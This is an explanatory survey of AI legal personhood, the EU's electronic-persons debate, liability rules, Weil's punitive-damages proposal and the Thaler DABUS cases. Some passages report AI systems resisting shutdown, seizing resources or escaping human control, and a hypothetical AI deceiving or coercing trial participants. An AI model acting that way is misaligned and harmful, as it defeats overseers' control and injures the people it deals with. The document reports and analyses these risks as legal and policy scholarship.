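# Legal personhood for AI, legal limits on powerful AI systems, and whether law can act in time

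## Legal persons, legal rights and three questions about AI

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Every human being is a legal person, and so are companies, states, churches and a river in New Zealand. AI systems are not legal persons, so when one causes harm or earns money, courts look for the people or firms behind it.

AI systems may come to match or exceed human abilities, which raises three questions about law. Could such a system hold legal rights and powers, and should it? Should governments limit the making and use of powerful systems? And do legislatures, courts and regulators work quickly enough for their answers to matter?

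The debate about AI personhood began in 1972, when the American law professor Christopher Stone published an essay on whether trees should be able to sue and wondered in a footnote whether the same analysis might suit computers. Twenty years later, Solum (1992) devoted an article to the idea, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. Legal limits on AI, and whether law can act in time, are discussed in a separate literature by writers who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) collected their proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and evaluated each kind.

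### What a legal person is

Lawyers call a human being a natural person. A juristic person is a non-human legal person, such as a company, that the law creates for practical ends. Solum used the American jurist John Chipman Gray's definition of a person in the technical sense, "a subject of legal rights and duties", which does not require a mind. Roman temples and medieval church buildings held rights. In admiralty, the law of the sea, a court can hear a case against a ship and find it "guilty". In an Indian case of the 1920s, an appellate court appointed a lawyer to represent a family idol while relatives disputed its custody.

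Gray himself found it odd to place a legal duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it. Solum answered, at least for trees, that such a duty can still change what people do. If a tree is liable for the damage its falling branches cause, somebody will call the tree trimmers.

Legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, and legislatures can grant only part of it. A company can own property, make contracts, sue, and commit crimes, but it cannot vote. Chesterman (2020) observed in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* that the law either recognises an entity as a person or does not, but the rights and duties that come with that status vary along a spectrum. The United States has arguably gone furthest in giving companies constitutional protection, yet even there a company has no right against self-incrimination. Ecuador's constitution gives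 nature rights but no duties. Giving an entity duties without rights works badly, because an entity that cannot own anything cannot pay damages. Anyone who proposes to make AI systems liable for harm therefore has to explain where the money would come from.

What people loosely call "rights" also covers several different things, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated in 1913. Four of them matter here, and the AI examples are all hypothetical:

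- A right is a claim on someone else's conduct. If an AI system had a right to its earnings, its developer would have to leave the money alone.
- A duty is something the holder owes. An AI system that crashed a car might owe the other driver the cost of repairs.
- A power is the ability to change legal relations. An AI system with the power to contract could sign a lease in its own name and become the tenant.
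- An immunity is protection against other people's powers. Owners can ordinarily sell their software, but a sale would have no legal effect on an AI system that was immune from it.

### Where AI systems stand now

AI systems are, for now, "tools and property", as Chesterman (2026) puts it in *From Slaves to Synths?*. Creators are responsible for harm the systems cause, and users are responsible for misusing them. Someone injured by a defective program may be able to sue the manufacturer under product liability law, as Solum noted in 1992.

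Contracts made by software do not require a new legal person either. Trading algorithms routinely make agreements with each other, and these agreements bind the firms that run the algorithms. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute, confirms that such agreements are valid. Chesterman compares the algorithm to a pen, whose slips bind the writer. Announcements that a program has been given a legal role tend to be inaccurate. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm said that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board of directors. The appointment had no effect under Hong Kong law, and the firm's managing partner later conceded that the firm merely treated Vital as a board member with observer status.

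The harder cases involve a liability gap, where an AI system causes harm and no person can be held responsible under existing law. A passenger in a driverless car did not steer it, and the manufacturer may have been unable to predict what it would do. AI agents, which pursue goals by acting over many steps with little human direction, make such cases more likely because the system makes more of the decisions between the instruction and the damage. The number of true gaps is disputed. Chesterman thinks writers often overstate them, and expects insurers to deal with driverless cars by insuring the vehicle rather than the driver.

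### Solum's trustee

Solum approached personhood by asking whether a court should allow a program to serve as a trustee, who holds and manages property for somebody else's benefit. Solum imagined a program that starts out as a human trustee's assistant, buying shares and sending payments to the beneficiaries. It becomes a better investor than people are, and the people who set up trusts begin to insist that the trustee follow its advice. One human now nominally runs thousands of trusts and gives almost no time to any of them. Eventually, to save the human trustee's fee, someone names the program itself as trustee.

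One objection is that a program without assets cannot compensate a beneficiary whose money it has lost. Solum replied that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. Crime is harder to address, because nobody can jail a program. If the purpose of punishment is deterrence, Solum thought this hardly mattered, because a program that cannot embezzle does not need deterring and would be a better trustee for it. But he had stipulated that the program could not embezzle, and he admitted in a footnote that a sufficiently complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, it is hard to see what punishing a program would mean. Solum left that unresolved, but pointed out that companies raise much the same puzzle and still face criminal liability.

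The other objection is that an AI would lack the judgement a trustee needs. Suppose a trust instructs its trustee to invest in Imperial Russian government bonds, and the revolution then breaks out. A court would tell a human trustee to stop buying, but Solum imagined a program continuing to buy because the prices were low. A trustee must also be fair between beneficiaries whose interests conflict, and must know when to settle a lawsuit. Careful drafting could remove some of these decisions from a simple trust, but anyone with the legal capacity to run the simplest trust may also run the most complex one, so an AI fit only for simple trusts would not qualify at all. In 1992 Solum saw no prospect of programs soon coping with complex, novel situations. A present-day language model would probably recognise the problem with the bonds, so responsibility is now the harder of his two objections to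 answer.

In Solum's other scenario, an AI claims the protection of the United States Constitution. The argument here is over consciousness and will, not skill at a job. Solum warned against inferring a moral right from a legal one, or the reverse. American companies, for example, have a constitutional right to free speech, but it does not follow that they have a moral one.

### Useful to us, or owed to the machine

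The trustee and the constitutional claimant call for different kinds of argument, which Chesterman calls instrumental and inherent. Instrumental reasons for personhood are based on its usefulness to us, and inherent reasons on what the entity deserves. Companies have personhood mainly because it is convenient, while a newborn child has it for being human. Chesterman complains that writers on AI present instrumental arguments while relying, without saying so, on the idea that machines are becoming like us.

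The Future of Life Institute (2016), a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, suggested that it might eventually make sense to recognise AI systems as separate legal entities and limit the liability of their designers, manufacturers and owners, in order to unlock the full potential of AI. Investors in companies already have similar protection, which lawmakers accept because it encourages enterprise.

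Legal personhood for AI could leave injured people to bear the loss. If a driverless car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car, which might own nothing. The comparison with companies is also inexact, because a company consists of human beings and acts through them, whereas an AI system is an artefact that human beings make. A defender of personhood can answer that the legislature should require insurance or capital before granting it, much as Solum proposed for his trustee. But Chesterman would require financial security from the humans and firms involved, and sees no need to create a new legal person as well. The instrumental case therefore depends on showing that personhood would achieve something that compulsory insurance cannot.

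In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, made an inherent argument for personhood when it sued on behalf of four captive chimpanzees. A New York appeals court did not dispute that the animals were intelligent and self-aware, but it refused them personhood because they could not bear legal duties. Chesterman noted that infants and people in a coma are legal persons even though they cannot bear duties either. The court's reasoning may be poor, but courts that refuse personhood to chimpanzees are unlikely to grant it to software. People are also unreliable judges of whether machines have minds. Some users of Eliza, a 1960s program that turned their own sentences into questions, insisted that it understood them even after hearing how it worked.

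Chesterman's 2026 chapter discusses a model for AI that some scholars find in Roman slavery. A Roman slave was property but could do business with a fund called the *peculium*, and AI systems could likewise have commercial capacity without personhood. Chesterman grants that a legislature could build something similar, but remarks that its origin in discarded slave law is a poor recommendation. He argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He finds no evidence of consciousness in any existing system, but would reconsider if a machine ever showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. The more modest options he lists include letting AI systems act on behalf of humans but never in their own name, and passing an exclusion law, a statute declaring that AI systems cannot be legal persons. Some US states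 have adopted such laws.

### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy stressed that an AGI would perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human cognitive ability. Sotala and Yampolskiy defined a catastrophic risk as one that might do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

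They found two main routes to such an outcome. In the gradual route, firms and governments hand over more and more decisions because machines make them faster and more cheaply, until people can no longer regain control of those decisions. In the sudden one, AGIs quickly become far more numerous or more capable, because there is enough spare hardware to run millions of copies, or because the systems design better hardware or better versions of themselves. Neither route requires the systems to be malicious. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system that was indifferent to people could still have reason to take what they need and resist their control.

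The survey also records many people who disagreed. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that can be improved indefinitely. The economist Robin Hanson expected very rapid growth but saw it as an economic transition similar to the Industrial Revolution. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied to the sceptics that an AGI would not have to be much cleverer than people to be dangerous if it could copy itself easily. Because experts disagreed so widely about when AGI would arrive, Sotala and Yampolskiy considered it unjustified to be confident that it was either near or far off.

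### Rules before harm and rules after it

Law can respond to such a risk before any harm occurs, through licences, bans and compulsory tests (ex ante regulation), or afterwards, through damages, fines and prosecution (ex post regulation). Ex post rules leave developers free to experiment and let a court judge what happened, but they do little good if the harm is irreversible or larger than any defendant could pay for. Ex ante rules can prevent the harm, provided that officials can describe the danger in advance. Chesterman writes that licensing, liability and sanctions all rest on the state's power to compel obedience, and that a superintelligence might evade that power. People who take that prospect seriously have reason to want rules that bind developers before such a system exists.

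Besides restrictions, Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey covered Hanson's proposal for a legal order that both humans and AGIs would have an interest in upholding. If AGIs respected property rights, people could live on their accumulated wealth, as pensioners do, even after their labour had lost its value. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted this, pointing to Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because the wage at which a horse could compete with an engine no longer covered its feed. AGIs that were better traders than humans could also strip people of their assets through a series of lawful bargains. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that only other AGIs that were already safe could enforce the rules against powerful AGIs, and they preferred to work on making AGI safe in the first place.

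Most of the survey's regulatory proposals were ex ante. Yampolskiy had co-written a proposal for review boards like those that vet medical research, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. Richard Posner, an American judge, wanted a federal board that could forbid scientific projects posing an undue risk to human survival. The most detailed plan, by a writer named Wilson, was a treaty requiring states to regulate or temporarily prohibit research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". All of these plans faced the same obstacles. A single country that stayed out could undo the effort, and the military and economic rewards of being first gave every country a motive to stay out. No one had drawn a workable line between AGI and ordinary AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy still supported regulation because they thought an arms race was among the worst possibilities,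 but they could not say which form of regulation would work.

They were more skeptical of bans. Some writers wanted to outlaw AGI research or restrict computer hardware, and one pointed out that advanced chips come from a few expensive factories that a regulator could easily find. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that no society had ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology. Chesterman is less dismissive and cites human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as examples of red lines. But these are narrower targets than AGI, and he too doubts that a ban alone would stop a technology from spreading or that lawyers could easily define what to ban.

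Even supporters of regulation worried that it would come too late. Legislation tends to lag behind technology, a complaint now known as the pacing problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited a suggestion that governments might do nothing until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI plain to everyone. Full AGI might follow fairly soon after that, while a new kind of arms control treaty would take considerably longer to negotiate.

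## The European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider whether some robots should one day be legal persons. Until then, mostly scholars had discussed the idea. The request took up one sub-paragraph of a long resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which listed possible legal solutions for the damage that robots might do. The last was a special status that would make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

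Members also asked the Commission to consider more ordinary measures, including compulsory insurance, which makers or owners would buy as car owners do, and compensation funds for damage that no policy covered. Makers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund might get limited liability in return. A public register would link each robot to its fund by a number. Electronic personhood was an option only for "the long run". For the time being, the Parliament wrote, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot", and the longer someone had trained a robot, the more responsibility they should bear.

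The Parliament had physical machines in mind. Its criteria for a "smart robot" included "at least a minor physical support", so most of today's AI agents, which run on servers and have no body, would probably not have qualified.

The resolution had no legal force, although some newspapers described it as a proposed law. The European Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose legislation, and the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons, as the Parliament's press release noted. The press release put the vote at 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in the Parliament's legislative records, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, but news reports from the time agree with the press release. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who had written the underlying report, was unhappy with the result and blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open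 debate, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. Amendments had cut much of what she wanted, but the sub-paragraph on electronic persons survived.

### One accident under three rules

The Parliament was trying to close a liability gap. It accepted that existing rules worked when a victim could trace a robot's act to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it, but it feared that a robot that learned from its own experience might cause harm nobody could have foreseen.

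A hypothetical courier firm buys a delivery robot, follows the manual and installs every update. Over several months the robot learns that cutting across a cycle path saves time, and one evening it knocks down a cyclist. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to €300,000.

Under negligence law, she must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. If the courier had ignored complaints about the robot on the cycle path, the courier would pay. But if nobody complained, and the manufacturer tested the robot properly and could not have predicted the shortcut, then nobody was negligent and the cyclist bears the €300,000 herself.

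A product liability claim is easier for her to bring. Under the EU directive of 1985, which was in force when the Parliament voted, she does not have to show that anyone was careless. If she proves her damage, a defect in the robot and a causal link between them, the manufacturer pays unless it can establish one of two defences. It can argue that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the robot, because the robot picked up the habit later, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If either defence succeeds, she again has to show that someone was careless. The Parliament overstated the difficulty when it claimed that the directive covered only manufacturing defects, since a dangerous design also counted as a defect.

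Now suppose that the robot is an electronic person with an insurance fund, to which the manufacturer and the courier have contributed. The cyclist looks up the robot's registration number and claims against it, and the fund pays her without her having to find a careless human. But if the fund holds only €100,000 and the contributors have limited liability, she may never receive the other €200,000. The Parliament did insist that victims of personal injury should be able to recover full damages, whatever the legal solution, but that right is of little use to her if the robot cannot pay.

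In this third version, the fund compensates the cyclist, but a legislature could require the same fund for a robot that remained property. The legislature could also make the courier liable without fault, as many European countries already do with the keepers of cars. Personhood would add a named defendant and perhaps the capacity to make contracts, which the Parliament mentioned only briefly.

### The open letter of 2018

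Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter urging the Commission to drop the idea. Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries in April 2018. By 8 June there were 257, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by a legal scholar who had just signed.

The signatories rejected the claim that liability for self-learning robots would be impossible to prove. They thought science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements" had led the Parliament to overestimate what robots could do. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quotes them describing an electronic person as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Many of them also suspected that manufacturers would benefit most. *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (MIT Technology Review, 2018)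 reports their argument that the new status would let manufacturers escape responsibility.

Their legal argument, which UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduced in translation, went through the existing models for a legal person and rejected each:

- If robots were like natural persons, they would have human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, and these would conflict with the rights of humans.
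- If they were like companies, they would need human beings behind them to represent and direct them, and the signatories held that a robot has none.
- A trust would still need a human trustee in the end, and would not settle who was liable.

James Hughes, a sociologist who agreed that the robots of the time should have no rights, told Gizmodo that the human rights argument was circular. He said that all rights can conflict with other people's rights, and that a future robot might be enough like a human to deserve some. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at Harvard, agreed with the signatories on liability, pointing out that cats also make autonomous decisions but nobody holds them legally responsible.

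The human rights argument also does not apply to the Parliament's proposal, because an electronic person, like a company, could have had only some of the rights a human has. The comparison with companies raises a stronger objection to the proposal. If an electronic person needs human directors, an ordinary company could own the robot and be sued in its place. If it doesn't, somebody must explain who will respond to the lawsuit.

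Other doubts came from a seminar at Utrecht University that the RENFORCE author attended. One speaker questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status, because civil law belongs largely to its member states. The Parliament had defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control, and the author asked how anyone could tell when a computer was "taking decisions". On a loose reading, even the Game of Life, a simple simulation in which squares on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, takes decisions. Two other speakers argued that people could still trace the human involvement in what a robot did. That argument concerned the technology of 2018 and has weakened as AI systems have become more capable and harder to predict, but the objections about who directs and pays for an electronic person apply however capable the machine is.

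### A defendant with nothing to lose

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had published a fuller version of the liability objection in 2017. They accepted that a legislature could create electronic persons, but they expected people to abuse the legal status.

A firm could give its risky work to an electronic person and leave victims with only the machine to sue. Courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company, which means making the people behind it pay, but they do this rarely and unpredictably. They might have no precedent for doing it with a new kind of legal person. Bryson and her co-authors gave the example of the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the tin market in the 1980s. The price collapsed and the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the English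 courts found no rule that made the states liable.

There might also be no person behind the robot to hold liable, because an advanced robot might act for years without instructions from anyone. The law could require its creators to put money into an account in its name, but the money could run out. A lawsuit would then not deter the robot, because it would have nothing left to lose and prison is no threat to it.

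The usual reply is to make capital or insurance compulsory. Insurance works better, because an insurer pays each new claim while a deposit runs down. Premiums also restore some deterrence if the manufacturer or owner pays them and the insurer charges more for dangerous robots, because whoever pays then has a financial reason to make the robot safer. Bryson and her co-authors mentioned only an initial deposit, so compulsory insurance answers their point about empty accounts, at least for accidents common enough for insurers to price.

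Insurance does not solve the problem that electronic persons could protect firms from liability. Every policy has a limit, and if nobody owes the damages above it, firms have a reason to give their riskiest work to electronic persons. The same worry applies to Delaware's draft law for companies run by AI agents. Lawmakers could keep the makers liable above the limit, but then the electronic person would add little beyond what the insurance already provides.

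### What the EU did instead

The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and in October 2020 the Parliament gave up the idea. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. It asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk systems liable without fault and require them to carry insurance, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses. Under that law, the courier's insurer would have paid the cyclist if the delivery robot had counted as high-risk.

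In September 2022 the Commission proposed something milder, an AI Liability Directive. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made this easier. A court could have ordered a firm to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim showed that the firm had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. This would have helped a cyclist who suspected carelessness and could not get the robot's logs, but not one whose accident was nobody's fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so.

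The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, in 2024. Member states must transpose it, meaning write it into national law, by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The new directive makes several changes that matter for AI:

- Software is a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.
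- Courts must take into account a product's ability to go on learning after its sale, and a manufacturer that still controls the product, for example through updates, can be liable for defects that appear later.
- If the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its cause, and she shows that one was likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

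Under these rules the cyclist would have a good claim against the manufacturer, which could no longer escape liability merely because the robot learned the shortcut after leaving the factory. Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so if an AI agent gambled away someone's savings, that person would have to rely on contract or negligence. The EU AI Act would not help them either, because it sets safety duties in advance but creates no claim for damages. The EU has therefore narrowed the liability gap the Parliament described in 2017, and it has done so without creating a new legal person.

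### Fictional persons and legal identity

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) asked which legal status would keep the law coherent, meaning free of contradictions and arbitrary exceptions, as AI systems become more autonomous and more like people. They think treating AI systems as objects is adequate for the systems of 2025, but they expect it to cause problems later. People may want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, and none of these is possible with an object. If some countries allowed these things and others did not, their laws would conflict.

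They compare this with two kinds of personhood. The first is the "fictional person", their term for a juristic person such as a company, which the law can create and abolish. Even where a river has personhood, they argue, the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. An electronic person on this model would be an arrangement among humans about a robot. The second is the status of a natural person, which international lawyers call legal identity. The law recognises this status rather than creates it, and it brings rights to life and due process, and freedom from slavery.

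Alexander and colleagues concluded that fictional personhood would solve some problems for future systems but create others, and would not be a lasting solution. They tentatively favoured legal identity for at least some advanced systems, which is close to what the signatories of the 2018 letter had warned against. Their argument also depends on how much coherence should count against other aims. A right to life could prevent an owner from switching off a dangerous system, and software can copy itself, with each copy perhaps having the same rights. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, made a similar point to Gizmodo in 2018, when he warned against giving the vote to machines that a factory can mass-produce.

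### Harms that no defendant could pay for

Damages deter because a firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend money to prevent it. This stops working when the damages could far exceed what the firm is able to pay.

A developer worth $100 billion might build a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. If a safety measure that removed the danger cost $5 billion, it would be well worth the money for society, but the developer would expect to lose money by paying for it. Compulsory insurance would not correct this, because no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. The worst catastrophes might also leave no court to hear the claim.

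Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's actual loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The participants fall ill and the developer withdraws the system. A court can compensate the participants in the ordinary way, but the case also shows that the developer released a system it could not control, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done far worse.

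The punitive damages would reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked. Suppose that releasing a system with a certain fault carried a one in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $100 million. If such a system would typically cause five smaller accidents that reach a court, each judgment should include $20 million on top of the victims' losses. The developer would then pay for the risk while the company still exists and has money, and it could reduce the damages by taking more care beforehand.

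The main objection is that nobody knows the probability of disaster. If one expert witness put it at one in 1,000 and another at one in 10 million, the punitive part of the judgment would be $2 billion on the first estimate and $200,000 on the second, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. A defender can answer that regulators have to make similar guesses when they decide how strict a safety rule should be, and that a rough penalty is closer to the right amount than none. But a single mistaken verdict could bankrupt a company, whereas a regulator can revise a rule as evidence comes in.

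American courts would also have to change their practice, because they normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and Weil would drop that condition. The Supreme Court has also been suspicious of awards many times larger than the actual loss. Most European legal systems do not award punitive damages at all. Even in a country that adopted the scheme, it could deter only developers that expected smaller accidents to come before a disaster, so a developer whose system was likely to behave well until it failed disastrously would have little reason to fear it.

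## Stephen Thaler's lawsuits to have an AI named as inventor or author

In October 2018, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for a British patent on a new kind of food container. He stated that he had not invented it, and later named DABUS, an AI system he owned, as the inventor. He made similar applications around the world and also tried to register copyright in a picture that, by his account, another of his systems had made alone. Patent offices and courts rejected nearly all of these claims. None of the rulings decided whether an AI system could be a legal person, though people often infer from them that courts will never recognise one.

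### What Thaler asked for

DABUS is short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". The Federal Court of Australia described it in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021) as a system of many neural networks, each representing a word or an image. Random disturbances to the links between these networks produce new chains of concepts, and DABUS reinforces the chains that seem to offer the most advantages. Thaler credited it with two inventions, the food container and a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency.

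Thaler wanted patent offices to record DABUS as the inventor but grant the patents to him, because he owned the machine. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court described the applications as test cases through which he and his collaborators hoped to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that their owners can patent them. He argued that such patents would encourage innovation and public disclosure. A patent gives its holder a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works, so an owner who cannot get one has a reason to keep the invention secret.

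No court investigated whether DABUS had invented anything. The patent offices did not dispute Thaler's account, so the judges assumed it was true. The UK Supreme Court said that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself and called DABUS a highly sophisticated tool.

### The word "individual" in American patent law

American law requires an inventor to swear an oath, so Thaler submitted a statement on DABUS's behalf. He also filed a document purporting to transfer all of DABUS's rights as an inventor to himself. The US patent office refused the applications, and a district court upheld the refusal. Thaler appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, and lost.

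The Federal Circuit's decision in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) depended on the meaning of "individual". Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, but it does not define that word. The judges relied on a Supreme Court ruling, in a case about a different statute, that the word ordinarily means a human being. They also consulted the Dictionary Act, a general guide to the wording of federal statutes, which lists companies and other organisations "as well as individuals" and so treats the two as different. They also noted that the Patent Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself".

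Thaler pointed out that other sections of the Act use the word "whoever", which includes companies. The judges answered that a company can infringe a patent, but that this does not make it capable of inventing. He also cited a rule that how an invention is made cannot prevent a patent. The judges replied that this rule concerns whether an invention is too obvious to patent, not who may be an inventor. They called his policy arguments speculative and said that policy could not override a clear text in any case.

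The court began its opinion by saying it did not need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems, which it called "metaphysical matters." It also left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2023.

### Why owning the machine was not enough

The British Patents Act of 1977 defines an inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention", which is less explicit than "individual". The UK Supreme Court nevertheless held unanimously that a deviser must be a human being. It relied mainly on the Act's rules about who can be granted a patent. A patent can go to the inventor, to someone who was already entitled to the invention when the inventor made it, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person".

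These rules created a second obstacle for Thaler, who had to show how the right to a patent had passed to him. If a chemist invents a drug in the course of her job, the law gives the invention to her employer. If she is self-employed, she can sell her rights to a company by contract. In both cases the company's claim derives from a human inventor.

DABUS could not be the start of such a chain. It was not a legal person, so it never had a right to a patent that Thaler could acquire. Even if it had owned property, it had no legal power to transfer it. The British patent office's hearing officer made both points in 2019. A contract between Thaler and DABUS would not have helped, because only Thaler could have agreed to it.

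Thaler tried to avoid the problem by relying on accession, the rule of property law under which a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. He argued that the owner of DABUS owned whatever it produced. The Supreme Court replied that accession applies to physical things and that there was no principled reason to extend it to ideas. Unlike a calf, many people can use a container design at once without depriving Thaler of it. A patent would let him stop them, and Parliament had not given that right to the owners of machines.

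One judge in the court below, Colin Birss, agreed that DABUS could not be an inventor but would have let the applications proceed. The Act requires applicants to name whoever they *believe* to be the inventor, and Thaler had done so honestly. Birss thought the patent office should not reject an application at that stage just because the applicant's belief was legally mistaken. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported this view. The Supreme Court accepted that the office need not investigate plausible claims, but held that it could reject a claim that was legally impossible even if all the stated facts were true. If Birss's view had prevailed, Thaler could have pursued his patents without any court treating DABUS as a person.

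The European Patent Office refused Thaler's equivalent application in January 2020, and its appeal board upheld the refusal in December 2021.

### Victory and reversal in Australia

Thaler's only victory in court came in Australia, where the Patents Act does not define "inventor". On 30 July 2021 Justice Beach of the Federal Court ruled that an AI system could be an inventor under the Act. He observed that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "computer" or "dishwasher", and that agent nouns can describe a person or a thing. "Computer" once meant a human who did calculations. He also relied on the Act's stated purpose of promoting economic wellbeing through technological innovation. He thought that requiring a human inventor would defeat this purpose, because nobody could patent a machine's invention if it had no human inventor.

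The ruling gave DABUS no rights. Beach held that only a human or another legal person could own a patent, and that an AI system could be named as inventor but could never apply for a patent or receive one. He thought Thaler could probably claim the invention because he owned DABUS, much as the owner of an animal owns its young, but he did not have to decide this. He also doubted that DABUS was autonomous, as Thaler described it, and considered it only semi-autonomous. Two days later, Patentology's critical commentary *In Becoming the First Country to Recognise Non-Human Inventors* (2021) asked whether Australia was "a Hero of Progress, or a Chump".

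In April 2022, in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler*, five other judges of the Federal Court of Australia overturned Beach's decision. They held that every route to a patent in the Australian Act begins with a human inventor, and that something without a legal identity cannot transfer rights. They also criticised Beach's method, saying he had decided which policy was desirable and then treated it as the statute's purpose. Beach's reading had some support, because the Australian parliament had written the promotion of innovation into the Act. But according to the explanatory memorandum, that section did not change the ordinary meaning of the legislation, and a goal as broad as innovation does not settle who can be an inventor.

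The five judges also doubted Beach's premise that nobody could patent an AI system's invention unless the system counted as the inventor. Whether someone is an inventor is a question of law, so the parties could not settle it by agreeing that Thaler was not one. The judges suggested that his ownership and operation of DABUS might have mattered if anyone had argued the point.

South Africa granted Thaler a patent with DABUS named as inventor in July 2021. Its patent office checks the paperwork but does not examine whether an invention is new or inventive, and no South African court had considered whether a machine can invent. The grant is therefore weak evidence that South African law accepts AI inventors. The Federal Circuit dismissed the grant as irrelevant in two sentences, because the South African office had not been interpreting American law.

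### The picture with no human author

Thaler's copyright case concerned an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, his 2019 application listed a system called the Creativity Machine as the only author and Thaler as the owner, and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine". The US Copyright Office refused to register the image because it had no human author.

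In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at how the rest of the Act treats authors. For example, copyright belongs first to the author, and a machine cannot own property. Copyright also usually lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years, and a machine has no lifetime in that sense. The court concluded that the Act as a whole requires a human author.

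The Act treats an employer as the author of what its employees create at work, and the employer is often a company. Thaler could therefore argue against this reading by saying that authors need not be human. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Urges Supreme Court to Deny Cert in Thaler's Latest Bid* (2026) reports the response that the employer is only "considered" the author. Under this wording, ownership passes to the employer from the human who made the work, so the work still has a human creator.

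Thaler also warned that the ruling could endanger copyright in photographs, since a camera does much of the work there too. But photographers claim authorship of their pictures, whereas Thaler had named his machine as the author. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the Creativity Machine. The court held that he had waived this argument and refused to consider it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). It therefore remains undecided whether someone who makes a picture with an AI system can be its author, and how much they would have to contribute.

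In October 2025 Thaler asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether copyright can protect a work without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a human. That wording could have covered many pictures that people make by typing instructions into an image generator. The government asked the Court not to take the case, which it described more narrowly as being about an image with no identified human author. Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, noted that the government's brief relied entirely on the text of the statute and left open the harder questions about collaboration between people and AI. The Court refused the case without comment on 2 March 2026. The refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, and the justices could take up the issue in a later case.

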